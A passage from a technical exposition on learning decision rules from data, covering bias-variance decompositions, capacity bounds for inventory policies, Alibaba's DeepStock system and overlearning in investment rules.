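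A learner tests all its candidate rules on the same records, so chance patterns in those records affect similar rules in similar ways. Two stocking rules that order 9.1 and 9.2 units, for example, will look better or worse than they really are by nearly the same amount. Trying a thousand such rules therefore inflates the apparent performance of the best one far less than trying a thousand unrelated rules. This makes the number of rules a poor guide to how misleading the in-sample loss will be, and capacity theory uses better measures instead.

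In the examples so far, all the estimates are equally precise, so the curse inflates expectations without making the choice worse. If some estimates are much noisier than others, picking the highest also favours the noisy ones. Suppose projects are typically worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A rough study values project A at 10, with a standard error of 4, and a careful study values project B at 9, with a standard error of 1. If all these distributions are normal, Bayes' rule lowers the estimates to 6 for A and 8.2 for B, so B is the better choice. Smith and Winkler recommend such an adjustment and show that it removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good source for the required probabilities. The objection seems fair for a one-off project, but less so when a company has records of hundreds of earlier projects.

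### Losses other than the squared one

The decomposition into noise, bias and variance also holds exactly for the other Bregman losses. Pfau (2025) gives a short proof in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* and notes that these losses include the cross-entropy used to train classifiers and language models. The one change is that ā may no longer be the ordinary average of the learned rules. It is the value that, if it were the outcome, would give the learned predictions the smallest average loss.

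For the loss with φ(y) = −log y, this central value is the harmonic mean. Suppose the true variance of a return is 2 and a forecaster predicts 1 or 3 with equal probability, depending on the sample. The forecasts are right on average, but their harmonic mean is 1.5, so the forecaster is biased low under this loss. The average excess loss is 0.19, of which about 0.05 is bias and 0.14 is variance. The excess loss from forecasting 1 is about four times that from forecasting 3.

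No such formula exists for the supplier who pays a fixed amount for each unit short or left over. In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) considers continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction is exactly right. He asks when the expected loss is the sum of a noise term that does not depend on the learner, a variance term that does not depend on the outcomes, and a bias term that depends only on the two central values. He proves that this is possible only for Bregman losses and those that become Bregman losses after an invertible change of variable. One requirement is that the best prediction always be unique. The supplier's loss does not meet it, because every amount between the two possible levels of demand was equally good when late production cost $2.

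The supplier still faces a similar trade-off in practice. If demand has a smooth distribution, the expected cost curve is rounded at its lowest point, and the regret from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of the error. With shortage costs of 3, leftover costs of 1, and e normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, missing the best amount by 0.1 costs the supplier about 0.013, and missing it by 0.2 costs about 0.05. For errors of this size, the average regret is close to a constant times the sum of the squared bias and the variance of the amount produced.

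The difference is greater when a prediction is simply right or wrong. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2000), defines a learner's main prediction as the one with the smallest average loss relative to all the predictions it makes from different samples. This is the mean under squared loss, the median under absolute loss, and the most frequent prediction if every mistake costs 1. Bias is the loss of the main prediction relative to the best one, and variance is the average loss of the individual predictions relative to the main one. He then writes

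expected loss = c₁ · noise + bias + c₂ · variance,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the loss and the learner. Both are 1 for squared loss. With two possible answers and a cost of 1 per mistake, c₂ is 1 if the main prediction is the best one and −1 if it isn't. The other coefficient, c₁, is 2p − 1, where p is the share of samples from which the learner makes the best prediction.

If 80% of applicants of a certain type repay their loans, a lender's best prediction for that type is "repay", which is wrong 20% of the time.

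| Share of samples leading to "repay" | Noise | Bias | Variance | c₁ | c₂ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.56 |
| 0% | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.80 |

The lender in the second row usually predicts wrongly, and does better than the one in the last row only because its predictions are unstable. Domingos suggests that this helps explain why decision trees, which change a lot from sample to sample, often classify well even with little data. The benefit shrinks when there are more than two possible answers, because a wrong prediction may change to another wrong one.

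Domingos's formula keeps the definitions of bias and variance simple, but its coefficients depend on the learner. This dependence is why the formula does not contradict Heskes's result. Other researchers have compromised differently. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* traces the competing definitions to disagreement about which properties bias and variance should have, and proposes an explicit list of rules for them.

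### Choosing between a few actions

When there are only a few actions to choose from, an estimation error reduces the payoff only if it changes the choice. The contract holder, for example, could cash in for 10.5 or wait for an average of 11. Suppose the holder estimates the value of waiting from n records, and the estimate is normally distributed around 11 with a standard deviation of 2/√n. With 16 records, the holder wrongly cashes in about 16% of the time and loses 0.08 on average. The average loss falls to 0.011 with 64 records and to less than 0.0001 with 256. This is much faster than the fall in the estimate's mean squared error, which shrinks by a factor of four at each step.

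The gap between the holder's two options is 0.5, but in many problems the gap varies from case to case and is sometimes close to zero. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) studies such problems, including choosing a route when travel times are uncertain. In its simplest example, the decision maker observes x, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and chooses an action z between −1 and 1 at an average cost of x·z. The best choice is −1 if x is positive and 1 if it is negative.

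Suppose the decision maker knows that the average cost per unit of z is a straight line in x with a slope of 1, but must estimate where it crosses zero. If the true crossing is at 0 and the estimate is θ, the choice is wrong only when x lies between 0 and θ. These cases are a fraction |θ|/2 of the total, and a mistake in them costs |θ| on average, so the regret is θ²/2. With n records and noise of variance σ², the average regret is σ²/(2n). The usual theory, which must cover the worst possible problem, guarantees only that regret falls in proportion to 1/√n.

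Hu and colleagues generalise this by measuring how often the choice is close. Suppose the probability that the best action beats the next best by less than δ, ties aside, is at most proportional to δ^α. A larger α means fewer close calls, and α = 1 is typical when x varies smoothly. One method estimates each action's average cost by regression and picks the action with the lowest estimate. For standard regression models that include the true relation, its regret falls at least as fast as n^(−(1+α)/2). The regret of empirical risk minimisation falls as n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), up to logarithmic factors. When α = 1, these rates are 1/n and n^(−2/3). In simulations of the simple example, with samples of 32 to 2,048 records, the fitted exponents were −1.02 for the regression method and −0.67 for empirical risk minimisation.

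Hu and colleagues explain that the method aimed directly at the cost of decisions learns more slowly because it makes less use of the model. In the simple example, moving θ within the gap between two neighbouring recorded values of x changes none of the choices on the records, so the in-sample cost is the same for all those values of θ. Regression, by contrast, uses the size of every recorded cost to locate the line.

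This advantage depends on the regression model being right. If the model is wrong, empirical risk minimisation still approaches the best rule in its class as the sample grows, whereas regression may converge to a worse one. Hu and colleagues tested this on a route-finding problem with 40 road segments, whose costs depended on five observed features through a fifth-degree polynomial. Exact empirical risk minimisation was too hard to compute, so they used an established approximation that also trains on the cost of decisions. Regression did better when the model contained the right polynomial terms, and the decision-based method did better when both used a linear model. With a flexible model that could approximate the polynomial closely, regression again did better, with only slightly higher regret than with the correct model.

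## How the size of the class of rules trades one error for another

When the producer with a hundred records chose a number of bins, they also chose a class of rules, and so traded approximation error against estimation error. Write a* for the best rule in a class and v* for the expected loss of the best adapted rule. As before, a_D is the learned rule. Then

regret of a_D = [v(a*) − v*] + [v(a_D) − v(a*)].

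The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. The equation holds for any loss because v(a*) cancels, so it covers the supplier's loss, which has no exact split into noise, bias and variance.

Training a neural network often stops before it finds the rule with the lowest in-sample loss. The resulting difference in expected loss is a further error, called the optimisation error.

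### Approximation error is not bias

*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview by von Luxburg and Schölkopf, treats approximation error as another name for bias and estimation error as another name for variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the approximation-estimation and bias-variance trade-offs as qualitatively similar but not the same. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, work out exactly how the two are related.

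Suppose the earlier producer, who can make only 1 or 3 units, faces demand that is symmetrically distributed around 2. Under squared loss, each choice misses the mean by 1 and so has a regret of 1, which makes the approximation error 1. The estimation error is zero because both choices are equally good. But half of all samples will lead the producer to make 1 unit and half to make 3, so the average learned rule is to make 2, the optimal amount. The squared bias is therefore zero and the variance is 1. More records would not reduce this variance, since the samples would still be evenly divided.

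Brown and Ali show that, under squared loss, the squared bias equals the approximation error plus v(ā) − v(a*), where ā is the average of the learned rules. In this example, the difference v(ā) − v(a*) is −1 because the average rule is better than any rule the producer can use. The difference can be negative only if ā lies outside the class. It is zero for ordinary least squares, as it was for the bins, so the two splits are the same.

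The difference between bias and approximation error also matters for decision trees, because the average of several small trees is usually a larger tree. In an experiment on artificial data, Brown and Ali found that the squared bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep, although the approximation error was still positive. Zero bias therefore did not mean that the class contained the true pattern.

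### The largest gap in the class

The estimation error depends on how far in-sample losses can stray from expected losses. Let G be the largest gap between the two, in either direction, over all the rules in the class. Then

v(a_D) ≤ L(a_D) + G ≤ L(a*) + G ≤ v(a*) + 2G.

The first and last steps follow from the definition of G, and the middle step holds because a_D has the lowest in-sample loss in the class. The estimation error is therefore at most 2G. Statisticians call this a uniform convergence argument because it relies on the in-sample loss being accurate for every rule at once.

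Suppose the class contains M rules whose losses always lie between 0 and 1. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the in-sample loss misses the expected loss by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of the M rules misses by more than t is at most M times this. Setting the result equal to a small probability d and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − d,

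estimation error ≤ 2·√( ln(2M/d) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 records and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.146 for a thousand rules and 0.187 for a million. Making the class a thousand times larger raises the bound by less than 30%, while quadrupling the number of records would halve it.

The formula counts rules without regard to how similar they are, so nearly identical stocking levels raise the bound as much as unrelated ones. A class with only one rule has no estimation error, but the formula gives 0.086. If the shop may choose any level between 0 and 20, the number of rules M is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound.

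### Measuring capacity with coin flips

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of rules can match random noise. Flip a fair coin for each record and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the rule whose losses best match the flips, in the sense that they are high on the heads and low on the tails. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average quality of this match over all possible flips:

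R = E[ maxₐ (1/n) · (σ₁ℓ(a, Z⁽¹⁾) + … + σₙℓ(a, Z⁽ⁿ⁾)) ].

Suppose there are two records. Rule A has a loss of 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and rule B has the reverse. The better of the two rules has a match of 1/2 for three of the four possible pairs of flips, and both have a match of −1/2 when both flips are tails, so the average of the better match is 1/4. Rule A alone would average zero, and adding a thousand copies of it to the class containing both rules would leave the average at 1/4. If a class can produce any combination of zeros and ones on the records, its complexity is 1/2 however many records there are.

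The Rademacher complexity r is the average of R over all the data sets that the learner might have had. The largest amount by which any rule in the class has an in-sample loss below its expected loss is, on average over these data sets, at most 2r.

Reppen and Soner use this measure to bound the regret of a learned investment or production rule. Their Theorem 8.5 considers a sequence of ever larger classes, such as wider and deeper neural networks. For any small number ε, every class beyond a certain size satisfies

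regret ≤ 4r + 4B·√( ln(2/d) / (2n) ) + ε

with probability at least 1 − d, where B is the largest possible loss. The ε covers the approximation error and the other terms cover the estimation error. A larger network reduces ε but increases r.

The theorem assumes that the records are independent and that the classes can eventually approximate any bounded continuous rule. The costs and the equations for how the state changes must also be bounded and continuous. In the production problem, demand and production therefore need upper limits, since otherwise the squared gap could be arbitrarily large. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the in-sample loss. It does not specify how large the class must be to achieve a given ε.

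By Corollary 8.6, if r tends to zero for a fixed class as the number of records grows, the learned rule's in-sample, out-of-sample and expected losses all approach the expected loss of the best rule in the class. Reppen and Soner explain that neural networks meet this condition if losses do not change too sharply when actions change. A learner can therefore approach the best possible rule by slowly enlarging the network as the data grow. Enlarging the network while the data stay fixed leads instead to what Reppen and Soner call overlearning.

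Such bounds are often very loose. In the production example, total demand lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the squared gap can be as large as 9. With 100 records and d = 0.05, the second term of the bound alone is 4.9, whereas the average regret with ten bins was 0.029. The producer would need about 2.9 million records to reduce that term to 0.029.

One reason is that the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of demand. Another is that it adds the largest errors for a_D and a*, although both rules are tested on the same records and their errors partly cancel. The bound therefore shrinks only as 1/√n, while the producer's variance for a fixed number of bins shrank as 1/n.

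A learner can still gauge the capacity of a class to some extent by testing a rule on fresh records. Reppen and Soner show that a large gap between the rule's in-sample and out-of-sample loss is evidence that the class is complex relative to the amount of data. A small gap is less informative, because other rules in the class might have a larger one.

### Three classes of ordering rules

Even a loose bound can help compare classes of rules if it reflects how their errors grow. In *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, Xie, Ma and Xin (2026) use such bounds to compare classes of ordering rules that companies have used for decades. VC stands for Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded this theory of capacity.

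A shop's inventory position is the stock on its shelf plus the units on order, minus any units it owes to waiting customers. Under a base-stock rule, a shop orders enough to raise this position to a fixed level S whenever it is lower. The shop that topped up its shelf to 9 units every week was following such a rule.

Under an (s, S) rule, a shop orders only when its position is at or below s, and then orders enough to raise it to S. With s = 3 and S = 9, the shop orders nothing when its position is 5 and orders 7 units when it is 2. This makes sense if every order has a fixed cost, such as a delivery fee. A third kind of rule has a separate base-stock level for each week, so a toy shop can aim for more stock in December than in January.

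Xie, Ma and Xin assume that the shop has n independent demand paths, each covering T weeks, and that weekly demand has an upper limit. Demand may be correlated from week to week in any way. The loss is the average weekly cost. The table shows how the bound on expected estimation error grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Class of rules | Numbers to learn | Bound on estimation error | When the class contains a best rule |
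|---|---|---|---|
| One base-stock level | 1 | √(1/n) | No fixed ordering cost, and demand independent with the same distribution every week |
| (s, S) | 2 | √(log T / n) | Fixed ordering cost, the same kind of demand, and a very long horizon |
| A base-stock level for each week | T | √(1/n) | No fixed ordering cost, and demand independent from week to week |

The bound for the class with T numbers to learn does not depend on T, while the bound for the (s, S) class, which has only two, grows slowly with T. Extending the horizon from one year to ten raises the (s, S) bound by only about 26%. Xie, Ma and Xin prove that any argument based on uniform convergence must allow for some growth, because the largest gap over the (s, S) class can itself grow nearly this fast. The estimation error need not grow with it, since empirical risk minimisation may not choose a rule with one of the largest gaps.

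The result for separate weekly levels holds only when there is no fixed ordering cost. If there is one, a slight change in the levels can change when the shop orders, and Xie, Ma and Xin construct a case in which the capacity of the class grows in proportion to T.

### Why counting parameters misleads

Xie, Ma and Xin measure capacity by the pseudo-dimension, which is the largest number of demand paths that a class of rules can shatter. A class shatters a set of paths if each path can be given a loss threshold such that, for every subset of the paths, some rule in the class has a loss above the threshold on exactly the paths in that subset.

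For a single base-stock level S, this number is at most 2. The cost on each path is a convex function of S, so the levels that keep it below the threshold form an interval. Three paths give three intervals with at most six endpoints, which divide the possible levels into at most seven ranges. All levels within a range produce the same pattern of high and low cost across the three paths, so there are at most seven patterns, and shattering three paths would require eight.

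An (s, S) rule has more capacity because a small change in the minimum order, S − s, can change the timing of every later order. Suppose customers ask for one unit a week for five weeks, half a unit in the sixth week and nothing afterwards. Deliveries are immediate, and the shop reorders when it owes customers one unit (s = −1).

If S = 1, the minimum order is 2 units, and the shop orders in weeks 1, 3 and 5. After week 6 it owes a customer half a unit, which is not enough to trigger another order, so that customer waits for the rest of the year. If S = 3, the minimum order is 4 units, and the shop orders in weeks 1 and 5 and ends with 1.5 units on the shelf. A customer is left waiting for the rest of the year only when the minimum order divides 6 exactly.

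Xie, Ma and Xin build their lower bound from paths like this one. With suitable path lengths, they can produce high losses on any subset of the paths by choosing a minimum order that divides some of the lengths and not others. The number of paths for which this works depends on how many different primes can be multiplied together without exceeding T. The limit is three primes for T = 30 and four for T = 210, so the capacity grows slowly.

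Their upper bound relies on the fact that the order dates on a given path change only when the minimum order passes the total demand of some run of consecutive weeks. A year has only 1,378 such runs, compared with more than 10¹⁵ possible sets of order dates.

Rounding s and S to a fine grid leaves a finite number of rules but does not solve the problem in general, because for any grid there is a demand pattern on which the best rounded rule costs at least a fixed amount more than the best exact one. If customers buy only whole units, a grid of whole numbers is enough, and the bound no longer grows with T.

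The pseudo-dimension of the class with separate weekly levels does grow in proportion to T. For example, if each path has high demand in a different week, the shop can match or miss each peak independently. But missing one week's demand adds little to a cost averaged over T weeks, so most of these differences in loss are tiny. Xie, Ma and Xin therefore use a stricter measure, the fat-shattering dimension, which counts paths only if the rules can separate them by a margin γ.

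They apply this measure to the stock level in a single week, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The class can shatter at most 2/γ + 1 paths, or 21 if the margin γ is 0.1, whatever the value of T. Roughly, this is because the stock in any week depends on the most recent order and on demand since then. To separate the paths, those demand totals must differ by at least 2γ from one path to the next, and only a limited number of totals that far apart fit below the upper limit on demand.

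In the simplest case, where no stock carries over, the shop solves T separate one-week problems, each with n records. Each problem has an error of order √(1/n), so the average error per week is also of order √(1/n). The error in the total cost over the horizon still grows in proportion to T.

### Learning from a few simulated paths

In their simulations, Xie, Ma and Xin charged 9 for each unit short and 1 for each unit left over at the end of a period, and orders arrived immediately. They first used 20 demand paths and varied the horizon from 20 to 100 periods, with no fixed ordering cost. Demand was independent across periods, and its mean varied between 5 and 15 from period to period. They rounded demand to whole units, with a maximum of 20.

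The estimation error did not increase with the horizon for any of the three classes. It was highest for separate levels, lower for (s, S) and lowest for a single level. With one period, the learned rule's loss was 2.9% above the optimum. Xie, Ma and Xin report that extending the horizon to 100 periods raised the regret of the separate-level rules by only about 8%.

They then varied the number of paths from 2 to 20. One experiment included a fixed ordering cost K and drew demand from the same distribution in every period. Besides the usual (s, S) rules, they tested a simplified version that learns only S and sets the minimum order by a textbook formula,

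S − s = √( 2Kμ(h + b) / (hb) ),

where μ is average demand, h is the cost of a unit left over and b is the cost of a unit short. With K = 18 and average demand of 10, the minimum order is 20 units, or about two periods' demand.

In most settings, the simplified rules did better up to a certain number of paths and the full (s, S) rules did better beyond it. This was true even though the demand process was about as simple as possible and favoured the full class. When K was small, the formula was a poor approximation and the full class did better throughout.

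When there was no fixed cost, they found a similar crossover between using one base-stock level throughout and using a separate level for each period. With a longer horizon, the crossover came at a larger number of paths. A shop with one level can estimate it from every period of every path, while a shop with separate levels has only n observations for each. Separate levels were worthwhile with fewer paths when average demand changed more over time or when demand varied less around its average.

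A last set of simulations kept the class of separate levels and changed the learning method. If demand is independent across periods, the learner can build artificial paths by combining the first period of one path with the second period of another, and so on. Four paths over five periods give 4⁵ = 1,024 artificial paths. When demand was independent, this method beat ordinary empirical risk minimisation at every sample size from 4 to 36. The advantage shrank quickly as the sample grew, and with five periods it was below 2% once there were 12 or more paths.

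Xie, Ma and Xin also compared the two methods on correlated demand, giving both the full distribution instead of a sample. With the full distribution, empirical risk minimisation finds the best rule in the class by definition, so it was certain to do at least as well as the other method. Its advantage was greatest when high demand in one period tended to precede low demand in the next, and when the horizon was longer. Assuming independence therefore reduces variance but adds bias, as choosing a narrower class does.

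### Base-stock rules at Alibaba

Xie, Ma and Xin cite a deployment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba as evidence that restricting the class also works in practice. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which by October 2025 managed orders for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

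The system's neural network outputs a target stock level instead of an order quantity. The system then orders the target minus the stock already on hand or on its way, as a base-stock rule would. In a second modification, the network outputs weights for five quantities, such as recent sales and forecast demand, and the system uses these weights to combine the quantities into the target.

These changes do not make the class smaller. The target may depend on current stock, so the network can in principle learn to undo the base-stock form and produce any order it could have produced before. Xie, Hao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the changes as a way of steering learning towards sensible behaviour.

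They trained several versions on 50,000 historical 90-day demand paths and tested them on 5,000 paths from a later period. One learning method, DDPG, estimates the future cost of each action and uses these estimates to adjust the network. Without either modification, DDPG ran out of stock on an additional 10.1% of days and held stock 6.1 days longer than with both. A method that directly minimises the simulated cost, and so is closer to empirical risk minimisation, gained much less from the modifications. The base-stock form cut its holding time by about 1.6 days and left its stockout rate almost unchanged.

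Each version had only ten tuning attempts because each attempt took about 24 hours. Xie, Hao and colleagues explain that the modifications prevent obvious blunders, such as placing a large order when there is already plenty of stock, and help DDPG learn its cost estimates faster. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from lower optimisation error. Reduced capacity is a less likely explanation, since the network could still represent the same rules.

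In a pilot in July 2024, the stockout rate fell by 0.83% and holding time by 9.5 days, relative to products outside the pilot. But Alibaba had chosen the pilot products because their inventory was in a poor state, and some would probably have improved anyway. A larger rollout in April 2025 covered all international products and 87% of domestic ones. Compared with a simulation of the previous system, holding times were one day shorter for international products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. These smaller figures are probably a better guide to the effect on a typical product.

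### Letting the data choose the class

A learner rarely knows in advance at what point a complex class begins to outperform a simple one. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2016) proposes a method for choosing the class from the data. In its example, a policy maker uses a randomised trial to decide who should receive a treatment, such as a scholarship or job training. A rule might be to treat everyone above a certain age and below a certain income.

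The usual measure of capacity for such yes-or-no rules is the VC dimension V, the largest number of people whom the class can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. If each rule sets either a minimum or a maximum grade for a scholarship, but not both, V is 2. Given three students with different grades, no such rule selects only the middle one.

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan build on work by Kitagawa and Tetenov, who showed that the estimation error of the rule with the best in-sample results is at most of order √(V/n), and that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case without further assumptions.

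Some natural classes have an infinite VC dimension, such as the set of all rules in which the grade required for a scholarship rises with parental income. If V is infinite and a characteristic such as income varies continuously, no method can guarantee any particular rate of learning unless we restrict how outcomes depend on that characteristic. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan cite a related result by Stoye that flipping a coin for each person is optimal at any sample size if the policy maker minimises the worst possible regret with no such restriction.

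Their own method starts with a sequence of increasingly complex classes. The policy maker finds the rule with the best in-sample result in each class, subtracts a penalty for overfitting from that result, and picks the class with the highest remainder. Suppose the best in-sample gain in earnings is $900 per person if the programme must treat everyone or no one, $1,200 if it can use one characteristic to decide whom to treat, and $1,300 if it can use two. If the penalties are $100, $300 and $450, the remainders are $800, $900 and $850, so the policy maker picks the class that uses one characteristic.

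One possible penalty is twice the empirical Rademacher complexity, with each person's estimated contribution to the gain in place of the losses. It uses all the data and does not require the policy maker to know V, but it takes a lot of computation. Setting aside part of the sample and measuring how much worse the rule does there needs less computation, but leaves fewer records for learning.

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove that the expected regret of the chosen rule is at most

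minₖ { expected penalty of class k + approximation error of class k + √(k/n) }

plus a term of order 1/√n. The method therefore balances the two errors without knowing either. If the best rule of all belongs to a fairly simple class, the guarantee is nearly as good as if the policy maker had known which class to use.

The guarantee requires the penalty to be a reliable upper estimate of overfitting, which may be much larger than the actual amount. If the penalties in the example were twice as large, the remainders would be $700, $600 and $400, and the programme would treat everyone or no one. A cautious penalty protects against overfitting but can lead the policy maker to ignore a characteristic that matters.

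## How a flexible rule learns the future of its training data

The producer who divided early orders into 100 bins, with one past product in each, had an in-sample loss of zero. The best adapted rule has an expected loss of 0.25, so only an anticipative rule could do as well on new products. The producer's rule was adapted, because it used only early orders, but on its training records it performed as well as a rule that uses future information. Reppen and Soner call this overlearning.

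### A first observation that identifies the record

Take three of the producer's past products, with quantities in thousands of units.

| Early orders | Best production | Actual total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.62 | 2.12 |
| 0.32 | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| 0.70 | 2.40 | 2.90 |

Products with early orders of 0.31 and 0.32 have almost the same total demand on average. In this sample, the first happened to sell well later and the second badly. A flexible rule can make 2.12 of the first and 1.14 of the second, meeting both demands exactly. In effect, the rule uses early orders to identify each product, then makes the amount that product turned out to need. A straight line can't do this, because no line passes through all three points.

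The producer enters only the early orders into the rule. But the rule's coefficients already depend on the later orders in the training data, because the producer chose the coefficients after seeing the complete records. Reppen and Soner attribute the loss of adaptedness to this dependence. The coefficients contain no information about a new product's future, so the expected loss on new products cannot fall below 0.25.

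A rule can overlearn only if it can distinguish the records by their observations. In the shop with four demand paths, demand in week 1 is always 10 or 20. Among 1,000 records, about 500 have each value, and even the most flexible rule must give all records with the same value the same order for week 2. The order with the lowest in-sample loss is the average over those records, which will be close to the correct 10 or 18. But if the shop also recorded the exact time of each week's first sale, every record would be unique, and a rule could overlearn even if the time had nothing to do with demand.

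A decision made before any observation can't be overlearned either, because all records look the same at that point. If the shop had to choose its order for week 1 in advance, the average squared gap would be about 25 on a large sample, whatever class of rules it used.

### The two theorems

For each training record, find the sequence of actions that would have had the lowest loss on that record, with full hindsight. The average of these losses is

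L* = (1/n) · [min ℓ(α, Z⁽¹⁾) + … + min ℓ(α, Z⁽ⁿ⁾)],

where α stands for a fixed sequence of actions and each minimum is over all such sequences. Theorem 7.4 of Reppen and Soner states that if the data stay fixed while the class of rules grows, the lowest in-sample loss in the class tends to L*.

The theorem assumes that no two records have the same observation at any stage. For a rule that remembers the whole history, it would be enough for the first observations to differ. The theorem also assumes, as Theorem 8.5 does, that the loss and the state equations are bounded and continuous, and that the growing classes can approximate any bounded continuous rule.

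No rule can have an in-sample loss below L*, because a rule produces one sequence of actions on each record, and L* already uses the best sequence for each. Since no observation belongs to two records that need different actions, there is a continuous function that gives record i's best action whenever it receives record i's observation. This function is an adapted rule with an in-sample loss of L*. A large enough class contains a rule close to this function at all the recorded observations, and because the loss is continuous, that rule's in-sample loss is close to L*.

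Theorem 7.1 covers the limit as the number of records grows. Any anticipative rule has an in-sample loss of at least L*, for the same reason as before, and by the law of large numbers this loss approaches the rule's expected loss. In the limit, L* is therefore no higher than v_ant, the expected loss of the best anticipative rule. With a large enough class, the in-sample loss thus falls to v_ant or below, although even the best adapted rule has an expected loss of v*. In the production problem, L* is zero for every sample, v_ant is zero and v* is 0.25.

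The order of the two limits matters. Here the class grows as large as the existing records require before the number of records increases. If the order is reversed, the in-sample loss tends to v* instead (Corollary 8.6).

Both theorems compare the learner with someone who knows the whole path from the start. In Reppen and Soner's model, every path begins from the same known value, so the theorems apply without modification only if no decision is made at the start, as in both their examples.

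### An investor who remembers returns

In the investment example, the investor first borrows one dollar and spreads it evenly over a number of stocks, with no choice in the matter. After seeing the first returns, they choose how much to put into each stock for a second period. The interest rate is zero, and the utility of final wealth x is 1 − e⁻ˣ. The second-period returns are all fixed multiples of one normal variable with a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 44%, which is independent of the first-period returns. (Reppen and Soner print the standard deviation as 0.44%, but their solution requires 44%.)

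With one stock, the best investment is μ/(λs²) = 0.18/0.44², or about 93 cents, whatever the first return was. Leaving aside the first period's result, this investment has a certainty equivalent of 8.4 cents, meaning that the investor values it as much as a sure gain of that amount.

A flexible rule can do far better in-sample. It buys the stock after each first return that preceded a gain in the records and bets against it after each one that preceded a loss. As the bets grow, the in-sample utility approaches 1, the highest possible value. This happens with any number of records, as long as the first returns all differ.

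Suppose the investor always bets $5. On the training records, the rule is worth a sure gain of about $1.23. Now suppose that on fresh records the rule copies the bet from the training record with the nearest first return. The direction of the bet is then unrelated to the second return, and the rule is worth a sure loss of about $2.52. Baros and colleagues describe the extreme case of a strategy trained on a single price path in which the stock rose twice. It would invest as much as possible after the first rise and lose disastrously if the stock then fell.

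The theorems do not cover this example, because unlimited bets make the loss unbounded. But the construction in the proof still works, since there is always a continuous function of the first return that gives the right bet for every record.

### The experiments

Reppen and Soner trained neural networks with three hidden layers of ten units each on 100,000 simulated paths of this problem. The first-period returns were uniformly distributed between −50% and +50%. To limit overlearning, they stopped training when performance on separate validation data got worse. They then compared the certainty equivalent of each learned rule with that of the optimal rule on the same records. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

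| Number of stocks | Advantage over the optimal rule in-sample | Shortfall out-of-sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 70 | 7.3% | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| 100 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 23.7% |

A network for 100 stocks has more inputs than one for 10, and so more coefficients. To separate the effect of more coefficients from that of more stocks, Reppen and Soner widened the first layer of the smaller networks until they had as many coefficients as the one for 100 stocks. The gap was then 4.2% for 10 stocks, 15.3% for 40 and 21.7% for 70. The additional coefficients therefore explain some of the increase, but less than half. The control is imperfect because networks with the same number of coefficients can still differ in capacity, and Reppen and Soner acknowledge that the architectures were not quite the same.

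They suggest that records are easier to tell apart in higher dimensions. With one stock and 100,000 records, neighbouring first-period returns are 0.00001 apart on average, so a rule would have to change extremely abruptly to treat them differently. With 100 stocks, two randomly chosen records are typically about 4 apart, and even a record's nearest neighbour is usually more than 2 away, so a fairly smooth rule can give each record its own action.

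Without early stopping, the results were much worse. After 100 passes through the data with 100 stocks, the learned rule was 26% better than the optimal one in-sample, and the gap averaged 112%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points over 15 runs. After 200 passes, the in-sample advantage was 30% and the gap averaged 316%, so the average shortfall on fresh records was about 286%. A rule with a shortfall of 100% would be no better than staying out of the market, and these rules were considerably worse on average. The standard deviation of the gap was 540 points, so a few disastrous runs probably account for much of the average, which has a standard error of about 140 points.

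More data greatly reduced the gap. With early stopping and 100 stocks, the gap was 10.0% for 250,000 paths, 5.2% for 500,000, 2.4% for 1,000,000 and 1.1% for 2,000,000. Eight times as many paths reduced it by a factor of about nine. This is much faster than the 1/√n rate in the general bounds, and about what one would expect from an ordinary regression with a fixed number of coefficients.

These networks were far from the limit in Theorem 7.4. With three layers of ten units, they had at most a few thousand coefficients, far too few to learn a separate bet for each of 100,000 records. They did 10% to 30% better than the optimal rule in-sample, whereas a rule that fully overlearned the data could have an arbitrarily high certainty equivalent. So the experiments seem to show ordinary estimation error, in a problem where bad bets are very costly, more than the complete loss of adaptedness that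 the theorem describes.

### Similar distributions can pose different problems

The additional paths helped because the size of the network was fixed. If any rule is allowed, more records make no difference. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Convergence of the Smoothed Empirical Process in Nested Distance*, show this with two independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. Someone sees the first number and guesses the second, and the loss is the absolute error. The best guess is always 1/2, with an expected loss of 1/4. In a sample, the first numbers all differ with probability one, so a rule can match each of them to the second number recorded with it, and the lowest in-sample loss is zero however large the sample.

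This may seem odd, because a large sample resembles the distribution it came from. To measure the resemblance, let the empirical distribution give probability 1/n to each of the n recorded paths. Its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Under mild conditions, this distance tends to zero as the sample grows.

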